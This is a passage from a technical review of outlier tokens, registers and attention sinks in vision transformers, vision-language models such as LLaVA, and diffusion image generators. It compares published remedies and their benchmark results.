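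Chen and colleagues tested only Base-size models, and averaging could work less well on the giant DINOv2. If a patch is an outlier in one of ten versions, its vector of norm 434 contributes a vector of norm 43 to the average. The nine ordinary vectors, each of norm 57.6, together contribute a vector of norm at most 52, so the target would still contain a large part of the outlier. A median for each coordinate would be less sensitive to a single extreme value.

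The clearest gains are in segmentation with CLIP, where the model compares each patch with the category names. PH-Reg averaged 41.85 mIoU on eight benchmarks, compared with 32.21 for the original model evaluated the same way. But the teacher also used NACLIP, which modifies attention so that each patch attends more to its neighbours. NACLIP alone scored 39.41, so copying the teacher's attention could account for about three quarters of the improvement.

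In linear probes on ADE20k, PH-Reg raised OpenCLIP from 37.68 to 39.32 mIoU and DINOv2 from 47.82 to 48.66. The older denoising method did slightly better on DINOv2 (48.86) but lowered OpenCLIP to 36.69. Chen and colleagues think this is because the older method assumes that artifacts stay at fixed positions, which is mostly true of DINOv2 but not of CLIP.

These results are weak evidence about the function of outlier tokens, because PH-Reg removes artifacts of any kind. DINOv2-Base has no clear outliers at its output, so its improvement probably comes from removing position-locked artifacts. It is also unclear how much the registers contribute. Adding one register made the student's features much closer to the target, but so did training the last layer, and this test measured similarity to the target rather than segmentation performance.

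Chen and colleagues also report that artifacts in CLIP and OpenCLIP usually have lower norms than the surrounding patches, which seems to contradict the high-norm outliers that others found in OpenCLIP-Base. This may be because PH-Reg takes CLIP features from the values of the last attention block. OpenCLIP's value matrix largely removes the direction that outliers share, so a token could have a high norm in the residual stream and a low one in the values. This would not explain why artifacts in DFN-CLIP, a similar model trained on different data, have higher norms than their surroundings.

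### Choosing a remedy

The table gives each method's result on DINOv2. The baselines differ because the methods used different model sizes and training data, so only the changes within a row are meaningful.

| Remedy | Training needed | What changes | Segmentation, ADE20k (mIoU) | Object discovery, VOC 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained registers, Large | Full training from the start | Four learned tokens | 46.6 → 47.9 | 35.3 → 55.4 |
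| Test-time register, Large | None | One added token and the activations of 45 neurons | 48.2 → 49.1 | 32.2 → 53.8 |
| SINDER, giant | About six hours on one processor | Singular values | 48.8 → 51.1 | – |
| PH-Reg, Base | 100 passes through unlabelled images on four processors | 16 learned tokens, position vectors, patch embedding and last layer | 47.8 → 48.7 | – |

Adding registers to a new model before training takes little extra compute. For a trained model with clear outliers, a test-time register is the easiest option, especially for object discovery. A test-time register can't help a model without outliers, but PH-Reg can still remove other artifacts. SINDER has the largest segmentation gain, but its published results cover only the giant DINOv2.

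### When a clean attention map misleads

Registers make attention maps look cleaner, but in large models these maps may say little about how the network forms its image representation. Lappe and Giese split what the CLS token receives from the last attention block into two parts:

$$o_{\text{CLS}} = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

An attention map shows only the weights $a_i$ in the first sum. If the second sum dominates, the map can look convincing even though it describes only a minor part of the result.

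On photographs from COCO, the CLS token in the Small and Base versions of DINOv2 with registers attended mainly to patches. In the Large and giant versions, it attended more to registers. The balance in the giant model varied widely between images, and in some the CLS token gave the patches almost no attention.

Attention weights don't show how much each part contributes, so Lappe and Giese also removed one part at a time and compared the results with the normal CLS output. They used linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether two sets of vectors have the same pattern of similarities between images. With one row per image in $X$ and $Y$, after subtracting the mean from each column, it is

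$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\,\mathrm{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}$$

A value of 1 means that the patterns match. In the two smaller models, the output from patches alone matched the normal output almost perfectly. This match got much worse as model size increased, and in the giant model the output from registers alone was closer to the normal output than the output from patches alone.

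A classification test gave a similar result. A classifier trained on normal CLS outputs, using one image from each of 1,000 categories, did badly on the patch-only outputs of the two larger models. This is weaker evidence than the CKA comparison, because the registers could be adding the same vector to every output. Removing that vector would make the classifier less accurate even if all the information about the image came from the patches.

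Sun and colleagues set the giant model's registers to their average values without lowering its accuracy, so the class information must be able to reach the output through the patches or the CLS token.

The CLS token's residual stream may reconcile the two findings. Lappe and Giese left it out of their register comparison but examined it separately in DINOv2 models without registers. In the giant model, the vector the CLS token carried over from the previous layer was much longer than the one it received from the patches, and was already very similar to the final output. The CLS token's output seems to be mostly formed before the last layer, so that layer's attention map shows only a late correction.

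Lappe and Giese recommend building future models without registers or the connection that carries the CLS token's state forward. They consider methods like SINDER the most promising way to keep image-wide information out of the patches. But SINDER keeps the CLS connection, so it probably would not make the giant model's last attention map more faithful. Adding up the patches' contributions over all layers would be a better guide than any single map.

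Even in DINOv2-Large, a cleaner map isn't always more accurate. When *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* used CLS attention to separate objects from background, the model with trained registers scored 33.9 mIoU, compared with 38.3 for the original. But it labelled 91.4% of pixels correctly, compared with 87.6% for the original, so which map is better depends on the measure.

### Registers in DINOv3 and ViT-5

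DINOv3 includes four registers. In the 7-billion-parameter test model, they raised classification accuracy from 86.4% to 86.6% but lowered segmentation on ADE20k from 53.2 to 53.0 mIoU. Two changes to attention gave lower segmentation scores than registers did. Adding a learned key and value to each head gave 52.7, and adding a learned vector to the attention output gave 52.2. On these two measures, the only benefit of removing outliers was a small gain in classification.

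Registers also failed to fix two other faults in the patch features, channel outliers and the decline in segmentation performance during long training. As segmentation declined, patch features grew more similar to the CLS token, and features from unrelated parts of an image grew more similar to each other. DINOv3's late training phase targets this decline and markedly improved performance on dense tasks within its first 10,000 steps.

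ViT-5, a 2026 redesign of the standard vision transformer, also has four registers by default. The ViT-5 paper reports that ordinary registers slightly lowered ImageNet accuracy and attributes this to rotary position encoding, which rotates each patch's queries and keys by an angle that depends on the patch's position. Ordinary registers have no rotation of their own, so they match some positions better than others, which biases attention.

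Giving the registers their own rotation, with different frequencies from those of the patches, solved the problem:

| ViT-5 version | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 82.04 | 84.02 | 84.61 |
| Ordinary registers | 81.95 | 83.90 | 84.37 |
| Registers with their own rotation | 82.16 | 84.16 | 84.86 |

The gain over having no registers is 0.12 to 0.25 percentage points, small enough that some of it could come from differences between training runs. Using 16 or 64 registers in the Base model gave 84.12%, slightly lower than with four. ViT-5's attention maps have fewer background artifacts than DeiT-III's, but its developers credit the position encoding as well as the registers. Measuring token norms in the versions in the table would show whether the registers absorb outliers or only add a little capacity.

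## Outlier tokens in vision-language models and image generators

Many systems pass the patch tokens of a vision transformer to a second neural network. A vision-language model uses them to answer questions about an image, and some image generators learn to produce new patch tokens. Whether outliers do harm depends on how the second network uses the tokens. A language model can lose a few of its hundreds of image tokens without answering worse. A method that keeps only a few tokens may keep outliers instead of more useful ones, and an image generator needs a usable vector at every position.

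### From the image encoder to the language model

LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model used in many studies, represents an image as 576 patch tokens from a CLIP encoder. A small network called the projector converts each token into a vector of the size the language model uses. The language model processes these vectors in one sequence with the words of the question. The projector handles each token separately, so an outlier enters the language model at its own position.

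*To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tracked outliers through LLaVA-1.5-7B. Most tokens had norms below 60 in the encoder, but typically three to five per image had norms above 100. While the model generated its answer, each of these outliers received 1.13% of the attention on average, compared with 0.15% for an ordinary image token. These percentages seem to be shares of the attention that goes to the image, because 570 ordinary tokens at 0.15% each add up to more than 85%. Together, the outliers would then receive only 3% to 6% of that attention.

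The language model also creates its own sinks among the image tokens, and these received 1.27% each. Luo and colleagues could tell the two kinds apart near the end of the language model by which coordinates had large values. These were 982, 2494 and 3263 for inherited outliers, and 1415 and 2533 for the language model's own sinks. The language model's massive activations on text also occur at 1415 and 2533. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Sinks Help or Hurt*, call the two kinds ViT-emerged and LLM-emerged.

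Researchers disagree about whether inherited outliers give the language model useful information. Luo and colleagues tested this on 600 questions, giving the model either only the outliers or only the other image tokens. With only the outliers, the model did well on the tasks labelled global, while leaving them out improved its answers about local detail. But the global tasks used simple images, and questions about these may be easier to answer with little visual information. A run with no image would show how much the outliers contributed.

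In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same model. The average outliers of different images had cosine similarities above 0.99, and removing the outliers before the language model changed its average score from 52.7 to 52.8. The similarity is weak evidence for their conclusion, since nearly parallel vectors can still differ in informative ways, as the class probes on DINOv2 showed. The removal result is better evidence, but it shows only that the model can do without outliers when it has all the other tokens. The opposing findings could both be right if outliers hold a rough summary of the image that the language model can also get from the remaining patches.

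The two studies do conflict on how much attention the language model gives the encoder's outliers. Fan and colleagues, using a lower norm cutoff of 75, report that it gives them little. Luo and colleagues found that attention rises with the norm, so a lower cutoff would include tokens that get less attention, but this seems unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference.

### Sinks that the language model creates

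Ngnawé and colleagues studied only the massive activations that the language model itself produces in image tokens. To exclude activations that were already present in the input, they left out every image token that entered the language model with a value of 100 or more at the coordinates where that model develops massive activations.

This rule identifies where an activation was written, but it doesn't establish that the token was ordinary before then. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the large values of inherited outliers appear at other coordinates, so a token could be an outlier in the encoder, pass the check and then acquire a massive activation in the language model.

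In the ten models that create these activations, a single block raises the value from the tens to the thousands. In one example from Qwen3-VL-8B, the sink in the text gets its massive activation at block 6 and the image token only at block 16. Ngnawé and colleagues tested what this later step depends on in three ways:

- **Blocking attention.** They stopped the future sink from attending to the sink in the text. This suppressed the massive activation on 75% to 100% of images.
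- **Swapping tokens.** They exchanged the future sink's vector with that of another image token. At the input of the language model, the activation followed the vector to its new position on 11% to 100% of images, depending on the model. One block before the activation forms, it did so on 63% to 100%. (These ranges leave out a model with only three test images, where it never followed.)
- **Removing the trigger.** They subtracted the input direction that sets off the activation, just before the MLP that writes it. The activations disappeared on clean images in six models and became 45% to 81% less common in the other four.

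The swaps suggest that the encoder and projector narrow down the candidates, but much of the selection happens later, in the language model. The selection is also fragile, since changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 could create or remove a massive activation in nine of the ten models. Yes-or-no answers still stayed the same in at least 93% of attempts.

Removing the trigger changed accuracy on a question-answering test by at most 0.6 percentage points in eight models. In Pixtral-12B, however, only 13% of captions kept their wording, compared with 63% after removing a random direction. Its caption and answer scores rose, so the activation affected the output but wasn't useful on these tests.

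The choice of language model seems to matter more than the encoder. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an image encoder but have different language models. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) found that sinks receive 2% of the attention within the image in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B. They counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times an equal share of attention and lay outside the object in question. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the models' training may also differ. Visual training also affects how often sinks form. In three models built on the same language model, Qwen3-8B, Ngnawé and colleagues found massive activations on 12.7%, 61.7% and 100% of images.

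Zhang and colleagues traced these sinks to their keys. With $k_j$ for the key of image token $j$, $k_t$ for the key of the sink in the text and $\bar{k}$ for the average image key, they computed

$$c_j = \frac{(k_j - \bar{k}) \cdot (k_t - \bar{k})}{\lVert k_j - \bar{k} \rVert\, \lVert k_t - \bar{k} \rVert}$$

This score separated sinks from other image tokens almost perfectly in all seven models with strong sinks, but the token's norm did not in some of them. The direction also causes tokens to attract attention. When the researchers gave eight random image tokens the key of the text sink, those tokens drew 91% to 97% of the attention within the image.

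They then removed the sinks by setting the component of each sink's key along the text sink's key to the median for image tokens, leaving the values and queries unchanged. The table covers four models on a test about small objects in detailed photographs.

| Model | Question's attention on the text sink | Most-attended image token lies on the right object | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57% → 67% | 0% → 47% | 73% → 73% |
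| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54% → 68% | 0% → 41% | 73% → 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 44% → 65% | 0% → 72% | 71% → 68% |
| Pixtral-12B | 40% → 51% | 0% → 16% | 50% → 50% |

The attention moved to the text sink rather than to the object, as expected if the image sinks had only been absorbing the heads' surplus attention. The sinks therefore reduce the usefulness of the attention map to people who rely on it much more than they reduce the quality of the model's answers.

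Gemma-4 is an exception. In most of its layers, a token can attend only to a limited window of preceding tokens, so the question's tokens are often too far from the text sink to attend to it. Image tokens act as sinks instead and receive 63% to 81% of the attention within the image. Their value vectors have ordinary lengths and dominate the attention output, so these sinks do pass information on.

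### A test-time register in LLaVA

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* tested whether the language model in LLaVA-Llama-3-8B needs the outliers from its CLIP encoder, in which case removing them should lower its scores. Editing 100 of the encoder's roughly 100,000 neurons made the outliers form in a test-time register, and the language model received the cleaned patch tokens but not the register.

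The average over eight benchmarks was 46.2 both before and after. Individual scores changed by −0.5 to +0.8 points, with the largest gain on HallusionBench, from 28.6 to 29.4. The language model evidently didn't need direct access to whatever the outliers held. The encoder could still use the register internally, so the result doesn't show whether the encoder needs it.

In the published examples, the register did change the language model's attention maps, removing bright spots that had appeared where the encoder had outliers. One cleaned map showed that the model had attended to the wrong person when asked about the man closest to the camera. The study doesn't score these maps, so the evidence for better interpretability is limited to a small set of images.

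Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *YARD*, did pass test-time registers to the language model, as part of a method for reducing false statements about images. The method runs the later layers of the language model twice, once with all the image tokens and once with only the registers and the text. If $\ell^c$ and $\ell^d$ are the resulting scores for each possible next word, it uses

$$\ell = (1+\alpha)\,\ell^c - \alpha\,\ell^d$$

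This lowers the scores of words that seem likely even without local detail. With registers in the weaker run, 19.7% of captions mentioned an object that was not in the image, compared with 21.7% with no image tokens in that run and 25.0% with randomly selected patches. Registers seem to give the language model some image-wide information without much detail, but the 2-point difference between using registers and using no image tokens is small. Using registers from a different image would show whether their content matters.

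### Pruning image tokens

Image tokens account for most of the computation in a vision-language model, so many methods discard the less important ones. A common rule is to keep the tokens that get the most attention from the encoder's CLS token, and outliers rank highest on that measure.

*SinkPruner* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1% of the tokens in LLaVA-1.5 are outliers, or six of the 576 tokens per image. Six hardly matter among 576, but they take up 9% of the places if a method keeps only 64 tokens, and 19% if it keeps 32.

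SinkPruner averages the 1% of tokens with the highest norms into a single token. It fills the remaining places with tokens that receive high attention or differ from those already chosen, and later prunes again based on the question. With 64 tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 96.5% of its original performance, compared with 93.2% for VisionZip, an older attention-based method. The table shows the effect of changing only the treatment of outliers.

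| Treatment of outliers | MME score | MMBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged into one token | 1,754.1 | 61.6 |
| Discarded | 1,737.0 | 60.2 |
| Treated like other tokens | 1,705.6 | 59.9 |

Keeping the average worked slightly better than discarding the outliers, which might mean the outliers hold something useful. The difference is too small to be sure, since the complete method scored 62.8 on MMBench in the paper's main results, 1.2 points more than in this comparison.

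Adding the norm filter to VisionZip is a cleaner test. With the filter, the model kept 94.9% of its MMBench performance at 64 tokens, up from 92.9%, and 91.8% at 32 tokens, up from 89.2%. The gain was larger at the tighter limit, as expected if outliers do harm by taking places from other patches. That would also explain why Fan and colleagues saw no benefit from removing outliers when all the other tokens remained.

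### Image generators

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* mainly examined a design in which a transformer, called the generator, learns to produce the patch tokens of an already trained image encoder, so it also learns to reproduce any faults in those tokens. A decoder then turns the generated tokens into pixels, and it needs local content at every position to do this.

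In the Base-size SigLIP 2 encoder, high norms appeared in the last few layers. They were most severe in the second-to-last layer and milder at the output, a pattern the paper tentatively attributes to a reconstruction-related part of SigLIP 2's training. The larger So400 version had two separate groups of outliers. Applying a test-time register once removed only one group, so the researchers searched for register neurons again and moved both groups.

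The generator had outliers too, but in its intermediate layers. They became milder as the noise level rose. During training, the generator receives a mixture of clean tokens $z_0$ and random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \alpha(t)\, z_0 + \sigma(t)\, \epsilon$$

More noise leaves less of the encoder's tokens in this mixture, so the pattern fits the paper's suggestion that the generator amplifies faults from the encoder. Such amplification can't be the whole cause, because outliers remained in the generator after a register had cleaned the encoder's output. A token counts as an outlier in the paper if its norm is more than twice the median, which is a fairly loose rule.

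The researchers left tokens with norms above 100 out of the training loss to test whether a few extreme values were disrupting training. They measured image quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. All models in the table use the Base-size SigLIP 2 encoder and were trained for 80 passes through ImageNet.

| Change | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 5.89 |
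| High-norm tokens left out of the loss | 6.06 |
| 36 trained registers in the generator | 5.33 |
| Test-time register in the encoder | 4.63 |
| Registers in both | 4.58 |

Excluding outliers from the loss did not help, which led to the paper's hypothesis about damaged local information. The test is weak evidence for that hypothesis because it excluded only 0.1% of tokens, about one for every four images, and left them in the generator's input. Adding a register to the encoder changes the tokens themselves, which may be why it worked much better.

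The encoder register accounts for 96% of the total improvement. The further drop in FID from 4.63 to 4.58 is too small to interpret, because the paper gives two FIDs, 3.95 and 4.11, for what appears to be the same DINOv2 configuration. The slight loss from masking is about as large as the gap between those two values, so it may not be real either. Using registers at both stages still helped with longer training, lowering FID from 3.85 to 3.26 after 800 passes. In a separate text-to-image model, the score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures match their descriptions, rose from 42.6 to 46.6.

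Retraining the decoder on the cleaned tokens improved its reconstruction of real images, but the FID of generated images was between 5.28 and 6.00. Some of the gain therefore depends on pairing the cleaned tokens with the original decoder.

Registers in the generator probably do more than absorb outliers. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts in DINOv2, but in this generator one register gave an FID of 6.16, worse than none. Four registers gave 5.47 and 100 gave 5.58. In a generator that works directly on pixels, registers lowered FID from 30.34 to 23.14, while extra tokens that carried information about the requested image lowered it to 15.51. Extra tokens can apparently help by giving a generator more room for image-wide information, so the improvement from registers doesn't measure how much harm the outliers did.
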